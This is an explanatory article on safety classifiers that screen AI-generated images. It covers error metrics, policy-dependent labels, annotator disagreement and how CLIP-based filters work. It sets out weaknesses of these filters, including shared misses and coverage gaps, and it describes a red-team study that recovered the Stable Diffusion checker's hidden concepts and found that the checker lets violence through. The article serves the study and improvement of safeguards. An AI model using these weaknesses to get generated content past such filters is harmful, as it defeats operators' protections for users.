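# Image safety classifiers for AI-generated images: how accurate they are and why they can fail together

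## What an image safety filter does and how its errors are counted

An image safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an image safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category such as sexual content or gore. A filter is a classifier used in a product, with a threshold (the score at which an image counts as unsafe) and an action that follows, usually blocking the image. Web platforms use these classifiers alongside human moderators to find unsafe images that people upload. Companies that run text-to-image models, which generate images from written requests called prompts, also use them to check generated images before users see them.

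Safety filters respond to a documented risk. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which text-to-image models produced unsafe content 16% to 51% of the time when users deliberately steered them towards it. It also cites the sexually explicit generated images of Taylor Swift that spread online in January 2024. OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, though The Next Web notes that the figure has not been independently audited. At anything like that volume, only software can check every picture.

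### Where a check can stand

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks ChatGPT runs when someone asks it for a picture (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a newer card, for version 2.6). A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the prompt and any picture the user has uploaded for editing before they enter the image generator. The same safety model checks the generated picture before the user sees it. A violation at any of these checks ends the request.

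A check can also run while the picture is still forming. Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, so a rough version of the picture exists well before the end. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) presents a check that can halt generation about halfway through. Halting early saves computing, since a check on the finished picture comes only after the generator has done all its work.

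Other checks happen after the user has the image. Platforms scan uploads, and a generator's operator can review past use. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated review of conversations with human review, and it sometimes suspends accounts.

An image safety filter checks the finished image, the last point at which the operator can keep it from the user. It protects people only if the operator runs it. Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, comes with a safety checker that withholds images after generation. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested the image generator on the website Lexica with examples whose images they knew the checker would withhold, and the site produced those images anyway.

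### Why the prompt does not settle the picture

Checking the prompt takes less computing than checking the image, because a blocked prompt never generates an image. But the same prompt can produce very different images. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with a country's name and the word "body" for 50 countries, and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. They attribute the gap to the training data, where 90 of the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" were explicit. The phrase itself is innocuous, and someone who types it may want a chart of average body sizes, so a prompt check must either block that person or allow a prompt that often produces nudity.

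In a larger comparison, Wang and colleagues sent the same 2,400 prompts with sexual content through five generators and had another AI model label the results. The share of explicit pictures ranged from 30.5% for FLUX.2-klein-base-9B to 76.9% for HunyuanImage-2.1. They also measured how often two ordinary prompt classifiers flagged a request whose picture turned out to be safe, and found rates between 35% and 49%.

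Those last figures overstate the problem. A prompt counted as risky from "strongly suggestive" upwards, but a picture counted as unsafe only when it was explicit, so a request for lingerie that produced a picture of lingerie was recorded as a risky prompt with a safe result. The test set also has a much higher share of risky prompts than everyday traffic. Neither problem explains the differences between generators, because all five were given the same prompts and their pictures were judged by the same standard. A classifier that reads only the prompt gives the same answer for every generator, and on many of these prompts that answer must be wrong for some of them.

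This study has weaker evidence for the opposite case, in which a harmless prompt produces a harmful picture. On one generator, 3.2% of the prompts without gore (about 250 of 7,896) led to a picture labelled gory. An audit of about 1,000 images found that the labelling model was more than 98% accurate, but errors on up to 2% of pictures could account for a good part of those 250. The Stable Diffusion results are better evidence on this point.

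### From picture to score

Qu and colleagues describe the usual classifier as having two parts. The first, a vision encoder, is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained to give similar embeddings to images with similar content. The second part, the head, is much smaller and turns the embedding into a decision. Developers rarely train an encoder specifically for safety classification. They usually use a general one, often CLIP, which was trained on images paired with their captions and can also embed text.

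Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Say that a photograph of a bloody street fight has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a poster for a boxing match (1, 0) and a bowl of fruit (0.8, −0.6), and that the phrase "graphic violence" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Each pair is an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. To compute it, multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, add the two products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. All four arrows here have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

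- street fight: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- boxing poster: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60
- fruit: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

A value of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubling both numbers in an embedding doesn't change the result, because only direction matters.

The simplest head uses this similarity as its score. Another kind learns weights from labelled examples. With weights of 1 and 2 and a constant of −1, for instance, the street fight scores 0.8 + 1.2 − 1 = 1, the poster 0 and the fruit −1.4. With either kind, the filter compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to block the image. A similarity threshold of 0.8 blocks the fight but not the poster, while a threshold of 0.5 blocks both. Whether blocking the poster is a mistake depends on the policy the operator wants to enforce.

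The head's only input is the embedding. If the encoder gives two pictures the same embedding, any head built on that encoder gives both pictures the same score, however good the head's training data is.

### Counting the errors

Suppose human reviewers have judged 20 of 100 generated images unsafe and 80 safe, and a filter gives each image a score between 0 and 1. A miss is an unsafe image that the filter labels safe, and a false alarm is a safe image that it labels unsafe. Each row below shows invented numbers for the same filter at a different threshold.

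| Threshold | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, shown (misses) | Safe, blocked (false alarms) | Safe, shown | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 56 | 95% | 44% | 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 80% | 67% | 0.73 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 78 | 50% | 83% | 0.63 | 2.5% |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter catches. In the middle row, that is 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked images that are unsafe, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe images that the filter blocks, here 8 of 80, or 10%. F1 combines recall and precision into one number, equal to twice their product divided by their sum. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a filter needs both to be high to get a high F1.

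Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the misses from four to one but triples the false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 reduces false alarms but increases misses. F1 is highest at 0.5, but that does not make 0.5 the right setting, because F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. The operator of a children's drawing app may well prefer 0.3, which lets fewer unsafe images through. Accuracy is even less helpful, because it is 88% at both 0.5 and 0.8, although the filter shows four unsafe images at 0.5 and ten at 0.8.

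Precision depends on the share of unsafe images in the test, so it can make a poor filter look accurate. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on 500 harmful generated images, such as forged records and dangerous instructions drawn as diagrams, and 200 harmless images of the same types. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 28 of the harmful images, a recall of 5.6%, and 11 of the harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. Because these two rates are nearly equal, its flags carried almost no information about which of these images were harmful. Its precision was still 72%, but a filter that blocked all 700 images would have reached 71%, because 71% of the images were harmful.

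Classifiers with nearly equal F1 scores can also differ in the errors they make. *InGuard* compares several sizes of one network for its halfway check. The smallest reached an average F1 of 92.7%, and the chosen one reached 92.9%. However, the chosen network had a recall of 95.6%, against 92.5% for the smallest, and it disturbed 9.4% of harmless requests, against 6.2%. Users would experience the two networks differently, and choosing between them is a matter of policy.

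Published figures for whole systems often use another denominator. Wang and colleagues report a "safety rate", the share of all requests that end without an unsafe picture. For the generator Z-Image-Turbo, the rate was 51.0% with no checks and 98.2% with conventional checks on the prompt and the finished image. The checks therefore cut the share of requests that ended in an unsafe picture from 49.0% to 1.8%, so they missed about one unsafe picture in 27, a decent result on this test set but weaker than "98%" suggests.

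### Two tools that do a different job

A detector of AI-made images checks where a picture came from, but Zhu and colleagues point out that knowing an image is synthetic does not establish that it is harmful. A generated beach scene is harmless, while a policy may forbid a real photograph of a killing. Similarly, the invisible watermark and C2PA metadata (a standard record of a file's origin) that OpenAI attaches to its images help others recognise them later but don't indicate whether they were fit to show.

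Hash matching is used mainly against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, explains that software computes a digital fingerprint of an image and checks it against a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, which works even if someone has resized or compressed the file. A newly generated image is not on that list, so the guide also recommends classifiers that can detect uncatalogued material. OpenAI warns that its general moderation tool is not a substitute for these methods, and the tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

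OpenAI released a classifier for such uncatalogued images on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). It gives human reviewers a risk score for each image and separately flags images that may be AI-made. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in the company's early tests, the new classifier sent 48% fewer images to reviewers than the existing system and found roughly the same number of abusive ones. Recall therefore stayed about the same, while precision almost doubled (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). Changing the threshold alone would not normally do this, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The figures are OpenAI's own, and nobody outside the company has yet published a check of them.

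### One filter or several

Operators commonly run more than one filter, hoping that the second will catch what the first misses. How much the second filter helps depends on how often both are wrong on the same image. Suppose an operator runs two filters on the 20 unsafe images from the earlier example, and each misses four. If their errors are independent, the second filter should also miss about a fifth of the first one's four misses, so on average 0.8 images get past both. If they miss the same four images, all four get through and the second filter adds only false alarms. Each filter has 80% recall in both cases, so their individual scores can't show which case applies.

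## What counts as an unsafe image

Whether a classifier's decision is a miss or a false alarm depends on the policy that defines which images are unsafe. The same image can break one company's rules but not another's.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much an image's label depends on the policy. Human annotators labelled 62 pairs of images under five policies. Each pair contained an unsafe picture and a copy edited to remove the offending detail. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. The strictest forbids any physical intimacy, even a couple embracing, while the most permissive allows a picture of self-harm. The researchers wrote both extremes to be counterintuitive, and real companies' policies differ less.

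Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, use policies closer to real ones, such as rules for a family service, a newsroom or a medical textbook. Of their 265 test images, 262 are acceptable under one set of rules and forbidden under another. They chose images near the boundaries, so the share would be far lower for ordinary pictures. To reach a verdict, three vision-language models (models that take an image and text and answer in text) first record facts about the picture, such as whether it shows exposed nudity or has a medical context. A fixed rule then turns those facts into a decision. For example, an anatomical photograph shows nudity in a medical context, so it is allowed under a medical policy that blocks nudity only outside medical or educational settings, but not under a family policy that blocks all nudity.

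### Three lists of unsafe content

Most classifiers have a fixed list of categories. UnsafeBench, a set of labelled images by Qu and colleagues, takes 11 categories from the content policy that OpenAI published for its DALL-E image generator in 2022. The table compares them with two later lists. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws its categories from regulations and the user policies of several image services. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also refers to company policies for the categories of its larger dataset, VisionHarm-T. The matches between lists are approximate.

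| OpenAI's 2022 category | What it covers | Nearest match in T2ISafety | Nearest match in VisionHarm-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hateful symbols, negative stereotypes | Hate | Hate |
| Harassment | Mocking, threatening or bullying a person | Humiliation | Part of hate |
| Violence | Violent acts, suffering | Violence | Violence |
| Self-harm | Suicide, cutting, eating disorders | No heading of its own | Self-harm |
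| Sexual | Nudity, sexual acts, arousing content | Sexual | Sexual |
| Shocking | Bodily fluids, obscene gestures | Disturbing | None |
| Illegal activity | Drug use, theft, vandalism | Illegal activities | Crime; weapons and substance abuse |
| Deception | Major conspiracies, geopolitical events | None | None |
| Political | Politicians, ballot boxes, protests | None | Political |
| Health | Disease, treatment, people who are ill | None | None |
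| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content | None | None |

Several of OpenAI's categories cover images that the company did not want its product to make in 2022 but that few people would call harmful, such as a picture of a ballot box or a vaccination. Three of these categories (political, health and spam) contain 1,082 of UnsafeBench's 4,048 unsafe images, or 27%.

Li and colleagues leave those three out and add a privacy group, which covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. They also add fairness, which a filter can't enforce on a single picture because it depends on the mix of people across many pictures. They measure it by comparing each group's share of a model's output with an equal split. The score runs from 0 (equal) to 1 (only one group appears). If 90 of 100 pictures of "a person who is attractive" showed men, the score for gender would be 0.53.

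Xu and colleagues give animal cruelty and disasters their own categories. The disaster category covers any picture of a flood or an earthquake, although the Adobe and Google rules cited for it concern deceptive content. Their second dataset, VisionHarm-C, uses a different list, which restricts pictures of alcohol for sale and of a thumbs-down gesture. Its definition of identity cards names Japanese and Taiwanese documents, which suggests that the list was written for a particular market.

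### Hard cases

Whether a painted nude counts as unsafe depends on the benchmark's definition. Qu and colleagues judge an image by its content and intention, regardless of its form, though they note that whether unsafe content stays unsafe in art is an open question. VisionHarm-C classes paintings, sculptures and "art pieces depicting an exposed person" as normal, but it restricts sexually explicit cartoons. A classifier that labels a painted nude safe may therefore be wrong on Qu and colleagues' benchmark and right on VisionHarm-C.

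War photography fits OpenAI's definition of violence, and Qu and colleagues' examples for that definition include combat scenes. Song and colleagues record whether a violent picture has a news or archive context, so that a policy can exempt journalism. The exemption makes sense for photographs because they document real events. But a classifier that has learned what news photographs look like could treat generated pictures in the same style the same way, even though they don't document anything.

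A hate symbol in a history lesson is harder to classify because the image often doesn't show the lesson. The definition in UnsafeBench names the swastika and makes no exception for teaching. Even where a policy does make one, a model may not apply it. Piao and colleagues showed a photograph of an old revolver in a museum-like display to QwenGuard-7B, a vision-language model trained to judge images against a policy. The policy allowed weapons in museums, but the model labeled the image unsafe, with an explanation that it had no educational content. Cropping the text out of an image of a swastika on a textbook page would remove the evidence needed to classify it correctly.

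An image of a real person in an invented scene may be considered unsafe because of who it shows, even if it breaks no rule about visible content. In T2ISafety, Li and colleagues file the prompt "Michael Jackson singing in dark" under public figures. Most of the other categories would not cover the picture.

### What the picture cannot show

The public-figures category depends on recognising a face, which a model can sometimes do, but the image alone may not show whether the person consented to it. A singer could commission a generated picture of herself on stage, and a stranger could make an identical one to deceive her fans. A classifier that receives only the image must classify both the same way.

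Suppose a filter checks 100 generated advertisements showing real people, of whom 70 agreed to appear and 30 did not, and nothing visible separates the two groups. Passing every image gives 30 misses, and blocking every image gives 70 false alarms. No filter that relies on the images alone can expect to beat 70% accuracy, however good its encoder is, because the images don't show who agreed. The operator has to get that information elsewhere, such as from a record of permission, or adopt a stricter rule that someone can check by looking, such as a ban on all sexual images of recognisable people. Intellectual property raises the same problem, since a picture of a Disney princess may be an infringement if a stranger sells it but legitimate if Disney does.

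The legal line between child and adult usually falls on a birthday, such as the 18th, but an image shows only roughly how old someone is. A fictional person in a generated image has no date of birth, so a policy can refer only to how old the figure looks or how old the prompt says it is. Li and colleagues sort people into children, young adults, middle-aged and elderly, but only to measure fairness.

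### How far annotators agree

People disagree about whether an image is unsafe even when it shows everything needed to apply the policy. Two UnsafeBench researchers independently labelled the benchmark's 12,932 candidate images as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third voted where they disagreed. The majority vote gave 6,098 safe images, 4,048 unsafe ones and 2,786 that the researchers set aside as not applicable, mostly because they were too blurry or garbled to judge.

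Qu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement between annotators with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two annotators might each label 40 of 100 images unsafe and 60 safe, which is close to the mix in UnsafeBench after discarded images are removed. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the images. If they agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.46.

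The UnsafeBench figure was 0.47, which researchers conventionally call moderate. By this calculation, the first two annotators disagreed on roughly a quarter of the images, or about a third if "not applicable" counts as an answer. The third annotator's vote decided the label for all of those images.

This limits what an accuracy figure can mean. If every image has a correct label and each annotator independently gets 15% of them wrong, two annotators would disagree on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of images, about the rate above. The majority label of three annotators would be wrong when at least two err, on 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6% of images. A flawless classifier would therefore score 94% against these labels. The true share of wrong labels could be higher, because three colleagues reading the same definitions are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

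Label errors can also make filters appear to fail together. If 400 of 1,000 images are truly unsafe and 6% of the labels in each group are wrong, 36 safe images are labeled unsafe and 24 unsafe images are labeled safe, so 412 images carry the unsafe label. Two flawless filters would both pass the 36 mislabeled safe images, and a researcher would record a miss rate of 8.7% for each filter, with every miss shared. If two filters with that miss rate erred independently, fewer than one in ten of each filter's misses would be shared.

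Qu and colleagues discarded 13% of the real-world images but 29% of the AI-generated ones. A filter in a product has to classify those images too, and the benchmark has no results for them.

More detailed rules seem to help. People who judged Song and colleagues' test cases against the written policies matched the benchmark's labels 88% to 90% of the time. About half of the cases are violations, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is roughly 0.78. Agreement with the benchmark's labels is easier to reach than agreement between two people, but the images were deliberately borderline.

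Detailed rules do not settle whose judgement the labels should reflect. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that safety ratings of generated images differed by the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. Raters disagreed less about sexual and violent content, but experts called some violent images unsafe that a more diverse group of raters called safe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) keeps information that a single safe-or-unsafe label discards. Its raters scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful each image was to them and how harmful it might be to other people, and the results are broken down by demographic group.

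A classifier can also learn the habits of the people who labelled its training data. Piao and colleagues found that QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that comes with its training data but 43.6 on UnsafeBench. The two benchmarks differ in their images as well as their labels, so policy doesn't explain the whole gap, but the higher score mostly reflects how well the model learned one group's rules.

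### Why two filters pass the same image

Two filters may both pass an image that someone considers unsafe because the operator's policy doesn't prohibit it. If an operator allows pictures of politicians, every filter that applies the policy correctly will pass a president's portrait. The portrait is unsafe under the UnsafeBench definitions, so a test on that benchmark would record a joint miss, an unsafe image that every filter in a group labels safe. Improving the filters would not change this result, because they already apply the operator's policy correctly.

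A gap in coverage is a different problem, in which the policy forbids an image but neither filter was built to detect it. Qu and colleagues compared the documentation and training data of five conventional classifiers with the 11 categories. Stable Diffusion's safety checker and another classifier, NudeNet, covered only sexual content, so an operator who ran both would have no check for swastikas. None of the five covered spam. The operator can usually close such a gap by adding a classifier for the missing category, but no image classifier could check for consent.

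A misreading occurs when the policy forbids an image and both filters are meant to catch it, but both label it safe. Of the three causes of joint misses, only a misreading is a shared failure to recognize unsafe content, so only it could come from a shared encoder. Counting joint misses without removing the other two causes would overstate how similarly the filters process images.

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues report 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V missed, and some of these misses are likely misreadings of the image. The images include tattooed swastikas and the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature. Q16 is a CLIP-based classifier whose scope includes hate, and GPT-4V is a general vision-language model from OpenAI. Two of the three prompts given to GPT-4V defined hate and included hateful symbols in the definition, so a different policy or a gap in coverage doesn't explain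 its misses.

The count is doubtful. The benchmark has 160 images in its hate category, and at the paper's reported miss rate of 14.4%, GPT-4V missed only about 23 of them. The rest of the count may come from other categories, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. A "safe" verdict also doesn't show whether a model failed to detect the swastika or detected it and classified the tattoo as harmless. Recording what a model detects before asking for its verdict, as Song and colleagues do when they build their labels, would help distinguish these cases.

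## Filters built on a general-purpose image encoder

Four of the five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench, all except NudeNet, begin by passing the image through CLIP. The four have different heads, and they don't all use the same version of CLIP. These classifiers are old for the field, but developers still rely on them. *InGuard* lists Stable Diffusion's safety checker, Q16, NudeNet and a classifier from LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets, among the widely deployed classifiers. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a method for making vision-language models safer, used Q16 and NudeNet to label its training images.

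The chance that two such filters misclassify the same image depends on what information the CLIP embedding contains and what each filter's classification head can extract from it.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover as many subjects as possible, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, many from English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

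Training works through the pairs in batches of 32,768. For each picture in a batch, the model must pick out its caption from all 32,768, and for each caption it must pick out the picture. Write s(i, j) for the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, N for the batch size, and τ for the temperature, a positive number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

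picture loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log[ exp(s(i, i)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

caption loss = −(1/N) × Σⱼ log[ exp(s(j, j)/τ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

loss = (picture loss + caption loss) ÷ 2

The loss function converts each picture's similarities to all the captions into shares that add up to 1, with higher similarities getting larger shares. The picture's loss is small when its own caption's share is close to 1. The loss for each caption is calculated the same way across all the pictures, and the total loss is the average of the picture and caption losses.

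Suppose a picture of a dog is in a batch with only three captions, and its similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.15 with the other two. At the starting value of τ = 0.07, the exponentials of similarity ÷ τ are 72.7, 17.4 and 8.5, so the right caption's share of their sum is 72.7 ÷ 98.6 = 74%. Training adjusts both encoders to raise that share. It also adjusts τ. At 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, the same similarities would give the right caption a share of over 99.99%.

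The shares depend only on the differences between the similarities. Adding 0.1 to all three similarities would leave every share unchanged, so a correct caption doesn't need a similarity near 1. Real CLIP similarities between a picture and a fitting phrase are much lower than the invented 0.96 in the street-fight example, and a filter that uses them may set its threshold at about 0.2.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train the model to predict each caption word for word. Training it to pick the right caption from a batch was roughly twelve times as efficient by their measurements. This task is also easier, so the embedding needs only enough detail to rule out the other 32,767 captions in the batch.

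### Why the head can be small

Image captions mention many of the things that safety policies forbid, such as blood, guns and nudity. An encoder that can match images with these captions must therefore represent those things in its embeddings. A developer can train a classifier to detect them from the embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled images than training a network from scratch.

When they built Q16, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) compared image encoders in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. They used photographs that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good, and predicted which end of the scale each one was on. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 78% accuracy with a linear head. A ResNet-50 first trained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fully retrained for this task reached 85%. The same kind of network trained with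 CLIP reached 91% with its weights frozen, and a larger CLIP encoder reached 96%. CLIP's larger encoders exceeded 90% with only 60 labelled pictures.

The task was easier than real filtering because the researchers kept only the 962 pictures with clearly bad ratings and the 712 with clearly good ones. They left out the 1,267 in between, which is 43% of the database, and a filter in a product would have to classify those too. The comparison between encoders still holds because all of them had the same test.

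A small head also adds little computation, because the encoder accounts for nearly all of it and one pass through the encoder serves any number of heads. LAION's detector takes embeddings as input, and LAION has used it to score the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B. An operator who already runs one CLIP-based filter can add a second head on the same embedding with almost no extra computation.

### Fixed concept vectors: the Stable Diffusion checker

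A classifier head that scores an image by its similarity to a phrase needs no training. The developer lists words for what the filter should block, runs them through CLIP's text encoder, and stores the embeddings.

Stable Diffusion's checker works this way, with an addition. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its rule from the public code. It stores 17 concepts, each with its own threshold, and three "special care" concepts that don't block anything by themselves. If the picture matches a special concept, the other 17 thresholds drop by 0.01. With v for the picture's embedding, c₁ to c₁₇ for the concepts, t₁ to t₁₇ for their thresholds, and s₁ to s₃ and u₁ to u₃ for the special concepts and theirs, the rule is:

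a = 0.01 if cos(v, sₘ) > uₘ for any special concept m, and a = 0 otherwise

block the picture if cos(v, cₖ) > tₖ − a for any concept k

The pseudocode in the study's appendix swaps the two values of *a*. The checker's own code, which Boykis (2022) quotes, starts the adjustment at 0.0. According to a comment in the code, a higher value makes the filter stronger and blocks more harmless pictures. This matches the description in the study's main text.

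Readers of the code can't tell what the concepts are, because the *safety checker* file contains only the 20 vectors, not the words they were computed from. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by embedding long lists of candidates with the same text encoder and looking for exact matches. They matched 15 of the 17 concepts and two of the three special ones, and made close guesses at the rest. A list that LAION had published but not linked to later confirmed their results.

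All 17 concepts refer to sex or nudity, and their thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22. The three special concepts and their thresholds are "young girl" (0.20), "young child" (0.22) and "little girl" (0.19). UnsafeBench refers to 20 sensitive concepts, but only 17 can trigger a block.

Suppose someone generates a picture of a children's swimming lesson. The thresholds below are real, but the similarities are invented. Concepts not listed score lower than those shown. "nsfw" means "not safe for work".

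| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Threshold minus 0.01 | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| young child (special) | 0.230 | 0.22 | does not apply | Yes, so a = 0.01 |
| sexual | 0.150 | 0.18 | 0.17 | No |
| explicit content | 0.160 | 0.19 | 0.18 | No |
| nsfw | 0.185 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Yes, so the checker blocks the picture |

A picture of an adult class with the same "nsfw" score of 0.185 would pass, because the threshold stays at 0.19 without a special match. The block is a false alarm. The rule lets the designers accept more false alarms for pictures with children, presumably because a miss there is so much worse.

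The checker ignores violence because none of the 17 concepts refers to it. Rando and colleagues found that it let through pictures of people being killed, even when the victim was a child. Matching a special concept doesn't help, because a match only makes the checks for sexual concepts stricter. An operator could extend the checker without further training by embedding a phrase such as "graphic violence" and choosing a threshold, though choosing it well would take labelled pictures. The developers have not documented how they chose their own thresholds. They told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to spare users from explicit words.

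### Learned prompts: Q16

Q16 also compares the picture with text embeddings, but its developers tuned those embeddings on labelled pictures. They began by embedding two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". Before tuning, the two embeddings did about as well as the ImageNet network with a trained linear head. The developers then adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly, leaving CLIP unchanged, so that they sorted the rated photographs as well as possible. The tuned embeddings, called soft prompts, no longer correspond to any sentence.

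With z₋ and z₊ for the negative and positive prompts, the rule is:

label the picture unsafe if cos(v, z₋) > cos(v, z₊)

Training converts the two similarities into shares, as CLIP's own training does, and minimises −log of the correct prompt's share. The classifier needs no threshold because it picks the prompt with the larger share.

In the two-number example from the first section, the unsafe prompt could be z₋ = (0.6, 0.8) and the safe prompt z₊ = (0.8, −0.6). The street fight at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to z₋ and 0.28 to z₊, so Q16 labels it unsafe. The boxing poster at (1, 0) has similarities of 0.60 and 0.80, so Q16 labels it safe. Subtracting the prompts gives d = z₋ − z₊ = (−0.2, 1.4). Multiplying d by each embedding number by number and adding the results gives 0.68 for the fight and −0.20 for the poster, the same as the differences between their similarities. This works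 for any pair of prompts scaled to length 1. Q16 therefore amounts to a single set of weights applied to the embedding, and the prompts are a way of finding good weights from few examples.

Q16's definition of "unsafe" is broad and comes from the people who rated the photographs. The name refers to the sixteenth question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting, threatening or otherwise cause anxiety. When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 over ImageNet, it flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million pictures. The classes with the most flagged pictures were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), and hundreds of ticks and spiders were flagged as well. Q16 also flagged swastikas, torture, nudity, and misogynistic pictures that an earlier manual survey had missed.

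Q16's developers built it to list images for a person to review, and they advised against simply removing what it flagged. With that review, a few hundred wrongly flagged pictures of gas masks do no harm. If an image generator used Q16 to block images without review, each of those pictures would be refused and the user wouldn't know why.

### Heads trained on labelled pictures

Another approach drops the text encoder and learns weights for the embedding directly, like the head with weights of 1 and 2 in the first section. A linear probe does this and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

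p = σ(w · v + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w · v is the weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and b is the constant.

*Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiHeaded, which has five such heads, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political pictures. Each head computes a score pₖ = σ(wₖ · v + bₖ) from the same embedding. The project's code, *unsafe-diffusion*, stores the heads as separate files, so an operator who doesn't mind political pictures could leave out the political head. Unlike the other classifiers in UnsafeBench, MultiHeaded was trained on generated pictures, though only 800 of them.

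Eight hundred pictures is a small set for training a linear head. A CLIP embedding commonly has 768 numbers, which gives the head 769 values to learn, counting the constant. With that many, it can fit almost any labelling of 800 pictures, including a random one, so a good score on the training pictures doesn't show that it has learned the general difference between safe and unsafe. That can only be tested on pictures kept out of training.

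LAION's detector is often described as a linear probe, but its head has several layers. UnsafeBench itself calls it linear probing in one place and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of several layers, in another. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes a small network that takes the embedding and returns a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means not safe for work. The documentation for NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, a version based on LAION's, lists the layers. They turn 768 numbers into 64, then 512, then 256, then one:

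h₁ = r(W₁v + b₁), h₂ = r(W₂h₁ + b₂), h₃ = r(W₃h₂ + b₃), p = σ(w₄ · h₃ + b₄)

The function r replaces every negative number with 0, and each W is a table of weights. Using r keeps the layers from collapsing into one linear step, so the head can treat a feature differently depending on what else the picture contains. For instance, it can count bare skin heavily in a bedroom and lightly on a beach, if the embedding captures the setting. This head has about 214,000 values to learn instead of 769, so it needs far more labelled pictures, though it is still tiny next to the encoder.

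### NudeNet, trained without CLIP

NudeNet uses Xception, an older type of image network that processes a picture through layers of small filters. The developers trained the whole network on pictures labelled for nudity. NudeNet's formula resembles that of a linear probe, p = σ(w · g(x) + b), where x is the picture and g is the network before the last step. In a linear probe, g is CLIP and stays frozen, whereas NudeNet's training also changes g. The network can therefore learn to keep any information that helps it recognise nudity, whether or not people mention it in captions.

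This takes many more labels. Qu and colleagues report that NudeNet's classifier was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled pictures, but that figure may belong to a different model. The package notes, notAI-tech's *An ensemble of Neural Nets for Nudity Detection and Censoring*, give it for NudeNet's detector, which marks the exposed parts of a picture, and mention the classifier's dataset separately. UnsafeBench tested the classifier, which gives one answer for the whole picture. notAI.tech describes its newer package, *NudeNet*, as a detector, so someone who installs NudeNet today may get a different kind of model from the one in the benchmark.

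Developers often run NudeNet together with Q16. *ShieldCLIP* labelled a training picture unsafe if either classifier flagged it and safe otherwise. The two have different encoders, which may help avoid shared mistakes on nudity. NudeNet covers only nudity, though, so the label for a picture of violence depends on Q16 alone. Any unsafe picture that both classifiers miss enters the training data labelled safe.

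### Which CLIP each filter uses

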